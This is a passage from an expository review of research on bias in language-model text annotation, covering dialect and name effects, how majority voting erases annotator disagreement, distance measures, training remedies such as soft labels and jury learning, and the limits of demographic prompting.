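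Törnberg attributes this to overcorrection. Racial discrimination by name in hiring is the best-known form of this bias and the easiest to check, so instruction tuning may have corrected strongly for it but not for other traits. Dialect is harder to recognise as a sign of race, which would explain why AAVE still lowered hireability by 30.5 points. Anyone who audited only names and hiring would therefore conclude that the models treat minorities fairly, or even favour them.

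Gao and colleagues independently found the same reversal. Of the 13 models in their audit released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and none significantly favoured White names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap in either direction. However, the contrast with earlier models rests on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models evaluating Japanese résumés favoured women, apparently because of their names, and that instructions to be fair did not remove the preference.

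These results are stronger evidence for the reversal than for its cause. Neither Törnberg nor Gao and colleagues compared the same models before and after instruction tuning, which would test the cause directly. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the pattern across groups. The most publicised American evidence of discrimination by name concerns Black applicants, yet Arab names gained more than twice as much as Black names.

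### Dialects outside the United States

The cues in Törnberg's study are American, and Törnberg warns that other countries may show different patterns. The dialect result, at least, extends to German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a passage in one of seven regional dialects beside the same passage in standard German, and asked them to assign adjectives to the two writers. One of the models, GPT-5 Mini, almost always assigned the words for "uneducated" to the dialect writer and those for "educated" to the writer of standard German. Because the models had to pick one writer for each adjective, even a weak preference could produce this result if it was consistent.

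To test whether the models were treating dialect as text full of mistakes, Bui and colleagues put random errors into the standard passages. The models linked the dialect passages more strongly than the garbled ones to every trait except friendliness, so errors alone don't explain the result. Friendliness was also the one trait on which the models often departed from popular opinion. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but when choosing adjectives, most of the models with a clear preference called them unfriendly.

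Comparing two Nigerian varieties helps to separate the effect of a variety's prestige from that of its speakers' identity. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured the probability that ten open models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "dangerous" after sentences in four varieties of English. Compared with Standard American English, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAVE and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and official life. The models evidently did not penalize every variety associated with Nigerians. But the effects were small compared with the variation between sentences, and a language model had written the Nigerian versions, so their polish may explain some of Nigerian Standard English's advantage.

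### The majority as the unmarked standard

These findings are linked to majority-viewpoint bias by the idea of an unmarked standard, the form readers take as normal unless told otherwise. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked three models to guess the race of people seeking advice. When the request contained no cue, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B nearly always answered "White", while the newer GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English.

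Language models can favor a prestigious dialect even when it is neither English nor the national standard. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, took sentences in Sa'idi, a less prestigious dialect of Egyptian Arabic, and usually changed one feature to its Cairo equivalent. Four of the five models rated the Cairo version most probable in about 80% of cases, even though the rest of the sentence was still in Sa'idi. Training text is a likely source of such preferences. Developers often filter it for quality, and earlier work described by Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, found that automatic filters tend to classify non-standard varieties as low-quality and remove them.

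A model can penalise non-standard English without working out who the writer is. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, OLMo 2 never identified the writer of an AAVE request as Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Its answers rose by 4% to 8% on two kinds of advice and fell by a similar amount on the third. Masking names and other details about the writer therefore won't remove the effect of dialect.

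Stereotyping differs from favouring the majority, however. Asian, Arab and Hispanic names all raised "intelligent", whereas White names would score higher on every desirable trait if the models simply preferred the majority group. A flattering stereotype can still be the majority's view of a minority, and the belief that Asian people are clever but unsuited to leadership is familiar in the United States. A model that repeated this belief would be following a dominant narrative about the group, in the terms used for the Mill Street example, without favouring the majority group on every label.

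Some of Törnberg's results fit neither idea well. Arab names made the label "angry" less likely, and Asian names lowered the models' judgments of self-discipline, although Asian Americans are usually stereotyped as diligent. Törnberg also didn't ask people to label the same texts, so we can't tell from this study whether the models' gaps are larger or smaller than those of human annotators.

Oldenhof and colleagues gave closely matched tests to 83 Dutch speakers and a set of language models, using words from Straattaal, a Dutch youth variety with vocabulary from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. Both the people and the models strongly associated the words with a migration background, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. The association is partly accurate, since Straattaal developed among young people from migrant families, but an annotator who relies on it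 would still be labelling the writer by vocabulary rather than by what the text says.

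## How disagreement among annotators disappears, and ways to keep it

A matched-pair audit needs no correct label, but most other tests compare a model's labels with a human reference set, which researchers usually build by majority vote. For the Mill Street item, three annotators chose "hero" and two chose "neutral", but the dataset keeps only "hero", so this man looks the same as one whom all five called a hero. The disagreement is lost before anyone trains or prompts a model. If the same two people dissent on 100 items, voting removes all 200 of their labels from the 500 collected.

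### Measuring a split

The study of politicians' names used entropy to measure how inconsistent a model was. Label entropy measures how divided annotators are in the same way:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of annotators who chose a label, and the sum is over all labels. For the Mill Street item, H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. An even split would give 1 bit. The vote reduces this item's entropy to 0.

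Entropy doesn't show which label the annotators favour, because a 3–2 split has 0.97 bits whether the majority chose "hero" or "neutral". Researchers therefore also measure the distance between two label distributions. The simplest measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no label in common. If three of five annotators chose "hero" and two chose "neutral", the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. A majority vote turns these into 1 and 0, which is a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A model that gave "hero" 55% and "neutral" 45% would be only 0.1 from the annotators' distribution.

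Voting hides more disagreement in some categories than in others. In the test set of the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the posts whose voted label was "offensive", compared with 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". This may be partly because "offensive" lies between the other two, so annotators can consider it either too harsh or too mild.

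### An early test of majority and minority labels

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models reproduce minority labels as well as they reproduce majority labels. It uses four datasets that preserve individual judgments, covering sentiment, offensiveness, hate speech and how widely people share various moral beliefs. The five models were Vicuna, Koala, Baize, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all from 2023 or earlier. For each model, the paper reports the share of texts on which the model's label equalled the human majority label and the share on which it equalled a minority label. On the sentiment data, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the majority label most often and a minority label least often of the five models, and the other datasets showed the same trend.

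A model's scores on the majority and minority labels aren't independent. When annotators split between two labels, a model that predicts the majority label well will score badly on the minority one, because it can't match both. A randomly chosen annotator is a useful benchmark for majority bias. On a 3–2 split, that person sides with the majority 60% of the time, so a model that does so 95% of the time leans towards the majority much more than people do.

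The paper also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels varied less than people's. The model often gave the same label five times to a text that the human annotators disagreed on. The repeated label wasn't always the majority's. The paper prints eight such texts, chosen to illustrate bias. The model's label matched the most common human label in four of them, a less common one in two, and no annotator's in two. One of the texts where it matched no annotator was a joke about an old dog learning new tricks, which four people rated 2, 3, 2 and 3 and the model rated 1 every time.

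The experiment is seriously flawed as a test of diversity because its five "annotators" were the same model with five combinations of temperature and top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. These settings change how widely a model samples from its probabilities, but they don't give it a different background or idea of what counts as offensive. The prompt did ask for the answers of diverse crowdworkers, but such requests may do little. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports relatively little variation among models that were given individual experts' writing and doctoral dissertations in order to imitate them. Models from different companies varied much more. Their disagreements helped to identify difficult texts, but two companies' models can disagree without either representing a human minority.

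Later work supports a milder version of the finding. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison by Inoshita and colleagues in which models reliably found the most common emotion label but did not reproduce the shape of human uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites Kulmizev and colleagues, who found that the spread of models' labels partly matched human disagreement, though this varied between models.

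### Training on problems with one right answer

Many recent models reason at length before they answer. Developers often train them to do this through reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, which rewards a model when software can confirm that its answer is correct, as with a maths problem. A contested label has no correct answer for software to confirm. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training makes models worse at predicting how people will split over a label.

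The study compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length, with ordinary instruct models built on the same base models. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The ordinary models answered either directly or after writing out some reasoning. The texts came from five datasets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. For each text, the models estimated what proportion of annotators would say "yes".

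The most informative results come from texts where at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. On these texts, the reasoning models outperformed ordinary ones in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual proportions, in percentage points, across the five datasets.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
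|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary, reasoning written out | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 series | 24.6 | 26.4 |

The damage is modest and depends on the comparison. Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than ordinary models that answered directly but worse than those that reasoned first, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer didn't clearly help. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek trained the smaller R1 models on reasoning written by the largest one.

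All the averages are poor in absolute terms. Since the minority's share was at least a third, the true proportion always lay between 33% and 67%, and a model that answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. The comparison is unfair to the models, because that constant guess relies on knowing that every text was divisive. But the models' larger errors show they often predicted a clear majority, or the wrong majority, where people were nearly evenly split.

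To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the written guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's responses covered how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with one answer makes a model more likely to treat other problems as having one answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues with a similar finding, that long reasoning mainly determined the final answer and did less to improve the predicted distribution.

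Asking a model for the proportion of annotators who would choose a label predicted disagreement better than sampling ten separate answers in 98% of the comparisons on divisive texts. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not sample from it. However, sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a researcher who chooses a method by its accuracy on majority labels may choose the one that hides more disagreement.

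### Asking for several viewpoints in the prompt

A lower-effort approach is to tell the model that the task is subjective, or to show it texts that annotators disagreed about. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the Gap* with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets: tweets about Brexit, tweets about American politics and Covid, and abusive messages to chatbots.

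When asked for each annotator's label separately, the models tended to repeat the same label, such as 1, 1, 1, 1. When asked for probabilities, they favoured stock answers such as 0.9 and 0.1, whatever the text. Choosing examples that annotators had disagreed about gave inconsistent results, and the order of the examples made little difference.

Asking for a single label while mentioning several perspectives worked better. On the Brexit tweets, this instruction raised the macro F1 of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model from 47 to 65 and moved the model's internal label probabilities closer to the human distribution. So these small models' internal probabilities reflected disagreement better than the distributions they wrote out. This doesn't contradict the advice to ask for proportions, because Ni and colleagues compared stated proportions with repeated answers, not internal probabilities.

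A much newer model handled the request for a distribution better. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect marked each comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three had said "yes", its answers had an average Manhattan distance from the real votes of 0.36 to 0.49 across the test sets, compared with 0.41 to 0.57 when they asked it for a single label.

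### Four ways to train on the individual labels

All the stronger remedies require the dataset's owner to keep each annotator's label with an anonymous identifier. Anyone with these records can calculate a majority vote later, but the individual labels are lost if the owner keeps only the vote.

The first remedy is to train on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each label. The Mill Street target becomes 60% "hero" and 40% "neutral" instead of 100% "hero". The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is −Σ target share × ln(predicted probability). With the voted label as the target, predicting "hero" at 99% gives a penalty of 0.01 and predicting it at 60% gives 0.51, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the 99% prediction gives a penalty of 1.85 and the 60% prediction gives 0.67, the lowest possible. Soft labels record how divided the annotators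 were, but not which annotators disagreed.

The second way is to give the model one output per annotator. A shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Each layer learns only from its own annotator's labels. This keeps track of who disagreed, but the model predicts poorly for annotators who labelled few texts. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, the busiest annotator labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676.

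Clustering addresses this by pooling annotators who label alike. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do it in four steps:

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate how often they agree on the texts that both labelled, corrected for chance.
2. Subtract that score from 1 to get a distance, so that people who agree are close together.
3. Group nearby annotators with a standard clustering algorithm, usually into three clusters.
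4. Take a vote within each cluster and train one output on each cluster's labels.

For the Mill Street annotators, this might put the three who said "hero" in one cluster and the two who said "neutral" in another, if the two groups also disagreed on other items. The smaller cluster would then have its own output. The method needs no demographic information, but the vote in step 4 still erases disagreement within a cluster.

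Finally, jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the user decide whose views count. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model predicts each annotator's vote from information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. The user then chooses who sits on the jury. Suppose the model predicts that migrants would call the Mill Street man a hero and that native-born readers would call him neutral. A jury of two migrants and ten native-born people returns "neutral" by 10 to 2, while a jury of eight migrants and four native-born people returns "hero" by 8 to 4.

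Choosing a jury is a value judgment, but jury learning makes that choice visible, whereas in an ordinary vote, whose views count depends on which annotators were recruited. The method needs demographic information about the annotators, and Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions for groups with little data can reflect stereotypes.

### Why averaging brings the majority back

Separate outputs preserve a minority view only until someone combines them. Suppose a model has learned to predict each of the five Mill Street annotators perfectly. Three outputs give "hero" a probability of 90%, and two give it 20%. The average is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2)/5 = 62%, so the final label is "hero", as it was in the original vote. Averaging can favour the minority only if the minority's outputs are much more certain than the majority's.

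Muhumuza and colleagues ran into this problem on HateXplain. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with separate outputs for 106 annotators, which they averaged. The second and third columns show how often each version matched the majority label, and the last column shows how often it matched a dissenting annotator on disputed posts.

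| Training method | Unanimous posts | Disputed posts | Matched a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% |

Muhumuza and colleagues report that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts followed the majority. That figure seems to include predictions that matched none of the annotators, since at most 58% equalled the majority label. Even at 70%, the models would side with the majority only slightly more often than people do, because an annotator picked at random from a 2–1 split is in the majority 67% of the time. But neither remedy noticeably increased the minority's share of the labels.

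The one clear benefit of the separate outputs was that the model was less confident in its mistakes on posts that had divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive". Its average confidence in these mistakes was 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. This could help a moderation team decide which posts a person should review. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test jury learning because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators.

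### Closer on average, but not on the right comments

The Arabic dataset allows a better test, because the same three people labelled every comment in a given dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models with each of the first two remedies and with majority labels. Averaged over the three dialects, the Manhattan distance between the models' predictions and the annotators' votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate outputs. Accuracy on the majority label, measured by macro F1, barely changed.

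These gains were small, and most could have been due to chance. Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the annotators on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A model that became less certain about every comment would produce the same pattern.

A harder test is whether a model can tell which comments will divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often models ranked a disputed comment as more divisive than one the annotators all agreed on, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best trained model was right 67% of the time, a simple method based on word counts about 60%, and GPT-5.6 Terra between 54% and 62%. The separate outputs disagreed with one another about as often as the annotators did, but often on different comments.

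GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes are also evidence that models don't always side with the majority. When only one of the three annotators had called a comment sexist, the model agreed with that person 51% to 59% of the time. Even with the annotators' own definition in its prompt, it also flagged many comments that none of them had called sexist, especially religious advice about modest dress. The model evidently applied a broader standard than most of these annotators. Most people in another population might share that standard, but Bazaid and Zubiaga had no labels from other populations to compare it with.

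Clustering produced the most impressive scores. Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages and raised the average macro F1 on hate speech from 61.2 with majority voting to 73.9 with one output per cluster. But they combined the clusters' outputs by vote and scored the result against majority labels. The improvement therefore shows that clustering can predict majority labels better, but it doesn't show whether minority labels are preserved.

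Some of the improvement also reflects weak baselines. On the Nigerian Pidgin posts, the majority-vote model scored 23.5 and the best clustered model 71.8. About 55% of these posts were negative, so a model that answered "negative" every time would score about 24. The baseline had probably learned little more than the most common label. In 25 of the datasets, every annotator had labelled every text, so the method gave each annotator a separate output instead of clustering them.

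Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change how people annotate. They suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5, and predict that this would reduce disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer scales increase disagreement. Both could be true, since people may differ more often on a scale but by smaller amounts. Muhumuza and colleagues also recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target, but acknowledge that this exposes those people to more abuse. They call for fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

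### Telling a mistake from a different view

Disagreement doesn't prove that annotators hold different views, because some minority labels are mistakes, and keeping those adds noise. Suppose three annotators all agree that certain comments are not sexist, but each clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. They will still split on 27% of those comments. Majority voting is the right remedy here because it cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

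Asking annotators to label some texts twice helps to distinguish random mistakes from differences in standards. Suppose there are two possible labels, all the annotators share the same standard, and each independently gives the wrong label with probability e. An annotator will contradict their own earlier label on 2e(1 − e) of the texts, and three annotators will split on 3e(1 − e). Random mistakes should therefore produce 1.5 times as many splits as self-contradictions, even if some texts cause more mistakes than others. A much higher ratio suggests that the annotators apply different standards.

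In the Arabic study, annotators contradicted themselves on 6.6% of 96 repeated comments. Random mistakes would then explain splits on about 10% of comments, but annotators split on 34.1%. Most of the disagreement therefore probably reflected real differences of view, although the sample is small and some annotators may have remembered their first answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four other tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. At that rate, mistakes alone could produce splits on 37.5% of texts, so this test couldn't detect real differences of view in a dataset with as many splits as the Arabic one.

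Bazaid and Zubiaga also hid 450 clear cases among the comments, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. Yet in the Moroccan group, one person labelled 33% of all comments sexist and another 55%. Careless people would probably have missed more of the clear cases, so these annotators seem to have applied different standards for what counts as sexist. However, the clear cases don't measure how carefully people read borderline ones.

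Another sign that annotators really differ is that a model can predict their disagreement from the text, since random mistakes wouldn't be predictable. Ni and colleagues trained small models on thousands of human judgments. For hate speech, the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement correlated at up to 0.55. For preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation was at most 0.02. The hate-speech disagreements followed some pattern, whereas the disagreements about chatbot answers may have been mostly noise, or may have depended on things about the annotators that weren't in the text.

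Labels can be predictable and consistent but still systematically mistaken. A person who thinks "offensive" means "contains a swear word" will make the same error every time, and a model could learn to predict it. The matching highlights in HateXplain have the same weakness, because someone who confuses two categories can still mark the right words. A researcher can show dissenters the definition again and ask them to explain their labels. If a dissenter withdraws the label, it was probably a mistake. If the definition supports both readings, the researcher should clarify it or keep both labels.

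## Whose judgments the labels match, and whether prompting for a group's view helps

HateXplain keeps each annotator's label but has no demographic information, so it can't show whether a model's labels match one group's judgments more than another's. Other datasets include that information and can show this. One is POPQUORN, a public collection from 2023 with 45,000 judgments by 1,484 Americans who stated their gender, race, age, occupation and education. In two of its tasks, annotators rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails from 1 to 5.

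Researchers disagree about what such data shows. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found that the judgments of 23 open models were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, analysed about 220,000 annotations from five datasets of offensive language and found that the effect of race varied between datasets, and that other features of the annotation process explained more than demographics did. Much of the disagreement results from differences in how studies measure closeness and which data they use.

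### Evidence of a lean towards White annotators

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) had nine older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, rate the POPQUORN comments and emails. For each text, they calculated how far the model's rating was from each group's average. On both tasks, most models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Gender made little difference, although most models' politeness ratings were slightly closer to women's.

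*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of individual POPQUORN annotators instead of group averages. The models' ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points further on politeness. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, and the annotators' demographics explained little of the overall variation.

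Age may matter as much as race. On offensiveness, the distance between the models' ratings and an annotator's grew by about 0.01 points per year of the annotator's age, which would put the models roughly 0.4 points further from a 65-year-old than from a 25-year-old. The largest gaps, up to 0.57 points, were on politeness, between annotators who had not finished high school and better-educated ones. But only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings came from people who had not finished high school, so this result is uncertain.

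Occhipinti and colleagues tested newer models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, on POPQUORN and a set of tweets rated for intimacy. They recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five ratings and compared them with each group's label distribution.

### Distance on a scale with an order

The Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the shares of each label, ignores the order of the labels. If every annotator rates a comment 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both get the maximum distance of 2. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) takes the order into account. It measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, multiplying each share moved by the number of steps it travels. In this example, the EMD is 1 for the model that answers 2 and 4 for the model that answers 5.

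For five ratings, the formula is

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

Here P₁ is the model's probability for a rating of 1, P₂ its probability for a rating of 1 or 2, and so on. The Qs are the same running totals for the annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance to a similarity score, 1 − EMD/4, which runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match).

One example is a Reddit comment that mocks politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men, four women and Llama 3.1 70B rated how offensive it was.

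| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

Llama's running totals are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The gaps add up to a distance of 0.97, so the score is 1 − 0.97/4, or 0.76. The same calculation for the women gives a distance of 1.45 and a score of 0.64, so Llama is closer to the men. Both groups have an average rating of 2.5, so comparing Llama with the group averages would show it equally far from both.

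Counting exact matches between a model's labels and individual annotators' labels can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model rates every comment 2. Among White annotators, 40% choose 2 and 60% choose 3. Among Black annotators, 40% choose 2 and 60% choose 5. The model matches 40% of the labels in each group, so a count of matches shows no gap. But the similarity score is 0.85 for White annotators and 0.55 for Black annotators, because the model's misses are much larger for Black annotators. When labels have no order, such as "hero" and "victim", a miss has no meaningful size, so counting matches is more reasonable.

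### How the number of annotators creates a gap

Comparing distributions has its own weakness, since a model can score lower for a group just because few of its members rated a comment. Suppose half of all White people and half of all Black people would rate a comment 2, the rest would rate it 3, and a model predicts exactly that. If many White annotators rate the comment, their labels will split about evenly, and the model will score close to 1 for that group. If only one Black annotator rates it, the distribution for Black annotators will be a single rating, and the model will score 0.875 for them, even though its prediction is equally accurate for both groups.

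That artificial gap of 0.125 is larger than the real gaps between the scores for White and Black annotators, which averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruct models. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen label per group for each text. Most of the base models' gap disappeared. The instruct models' gap also shrank, but every instruct model remained closer to White annotators. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly certain for instruct models, though its size remains uncertain.

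The results from Sun and colleagues may share this problem, because an average of one or two ratings is noisier than an average of six. Schäfer and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to it, because they measured the distance to one annotator at a time.

The average also hides differences between tasks. All 12 instruct models were closer to White than to Black annotators on politeness and intimacy, but only 9 were on offensiveness, where the gap averaged 0.023. On politeness, half of the models were closest to Asian annotators. The education results varied even more between tasks. All 12 models were closest to college-educated annotators on politeness, but 9 were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less on offensiveness. "White and college-educated" therefore describes an average over three tasks and may not describe a model's lean on a particular task.

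### Why the lean may not appear in other data

The three studies that found a lean towards White annotators all used POPQUORN, so they are not independent confirmations. They show that the result holds for different models and measures, but it could still depend on who took part in that project. The intimacy ratings come from a separate project and show the same lean by race, which gives the finding some independent support.

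Alipour and colleagues examined more datasets and found a less consistent pattern. Models agreed less with people on difficult texts. They agreed more with annotators who were more sensitive to offence and with groups whose members agreed with one another. All three effects can produce a gap between groups even if the model treats everyone's views the same way.

Suppose a model agrees with any annotator 80% of the time on easy comments and 50% of the time on hard ones. If 80% of the comments that White annotators label are easy, the model agrees with them 74% of the time. If half of the comments that Black annotators label are easy, the model agrees with them 65% of the time. The nine-point gap comes entirely from how the project distributed the comments.

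Disagreement within a group has a similar effect, because it limits how often any single label can match its members' choices. If 90% of one group agrees on a label but only 60% of another group agrees on one, even the best label for each group will match the first group more often. Studies therefore need to account for each group's label entropy, the measure of division described earlier.

But adjusting for everything can remove a real effect. If Black annotators are more sensitive to a certain kind of insult because they have been its targets, that sensitivity is part of how the groups differ. An analysis that holds it constant could find no effect of race, even though the model's labels still miss what many Black readers find offensive. The adjustment is useful for explaining why a gap exists, but a company that wants to know whom its filter fails also needs the unadjusted gap.

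Demographic groups are also a coarse way to describe people's views. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* uses two genders and three racial groups, and leaves out Hispanic and non-binary annotators because the data contained too few. A model could agree closely with some Asian Americans and much less with others, and the group's average would not show the difference. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, annotators' demographics accounted for only about 8% of the variation in labels of sexism in tweets, and the content of the tweet mattered most. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained models to predict individual annotators' ratings and found that they learned little from demographics and more from knowing which annotator had given each rating.

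The evidence suggests that models' labels on POPQUORN lean modestly towards White annotators' judgments, but it doesn't show that models generally adopt the majority group's view when they label text.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

An obvious remedy is to tell the model whose view to take. Demographic prompting does this by adding a description of a person or group, such as "You are a Black woman", before asking for a label.

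Sun and colleagues tried a prompt that asked how offensive, say, a Black person would find the text. On offensiveness, it brought GPT-3.5's ratings closer to those of Black annotators but made no difference to GPT-4's. On politeness, it moved both models' ratings further away. Some models also refused to answer more often when the prompt named a group, which could have affected the results.

A change in the model's ratings doesn't show that it has adopted the group's view. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo profiles that gave irrelevant details, such as a person's height, star sign and house number. These changed the ratings by about as much as the demographic profiles did, and sometimes more. But some of the demographic changes followed a clear pattern, while the placebo changes did not. For example, Claude's politeness ratings changed by an average of 0.16 points when the profile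 described someone aged 18 to 24, and 0.26 points when it described someone over 65.

The better test is whether a profile brings the model's ratings closer to those of real people in the group. In the Reddit example, adding "man" to the prompt raised Llama's similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91, while adding "woman" raised its similarity to the women only from 0.64 to 0.67. With "woman" in the prompt, Llama gave an 84% probability to the rating "not offensive at all", although one of the four women had found the comment very offensive.

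Occhipinti and colleagues repeated this comparison across their whole dataset. Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruct models, they improved five, made five worse and left two about the same. Larger models were closer to the annotators without a profile, but adding one helped them no more than it helped smaller models.

The average effect on instruct models was close to zero, but it differed between groups. Profiles for White people and men moved the models slightly closer to those groups' ratings, while profiles for Black people, Asian people and women moved them further away. The effect was worst on offensiveness, where asking an instruct model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. That is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one rating further from where Black annotators put it. For Black women, similarity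 fell by 0.087.

These results only loosely fit Occhipinti and colleagues' description of them as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. Women are not a minority of the population, and by education, the prompts helped people with a high-school education and hurt those with graduate degrees. The pattern also depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt presented the profile as an answer in an interview, the effect on instruct models was negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men as well as Black people.

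### When the right direction is still the wrong answer

A profile could fail because the model has a mistaken idea of how a group differs from everyone else. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by comparing how far the group's average rating was from the average of all annotators with how far the group's profile moved the instruct models' ratings. Both were measured on a scale from 0 (not offensive or polite at all) to 1 (very offensive or polite).

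| Group and task | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated offensiveness almost the same as everyone else, yet the models rated the comments as more offensive when answering as women. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the models raised theirs when answering as Asian annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the demographic profile in the prompt activates a stereotype of the group.

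The effect of prompting for a group's view also depends on the model's rating without a profile. If that rating is already too high for the group, raising it by the true difference between the group and all annotators makes it less accurate. Suppose all annotators give a set of comments an average offensiveness of 0.22, Black annotators give it 0.27, and a model with no profile gives it 0.30. The model's rating is already 0.03 too high for Black annotators. Adding the correct difference of 0.05 would leave it 0.08 too high, and adding an exaggerated difference of 0.08 would leave it 0.11 too high.

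The results fit this explanation well. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the further the model moved from the group the profile described, with a correlation of −0.93. Without a profile, base models rated the comments as too offensive. Most profiles lowered those ratings, which helps explain why base models improved for every group.

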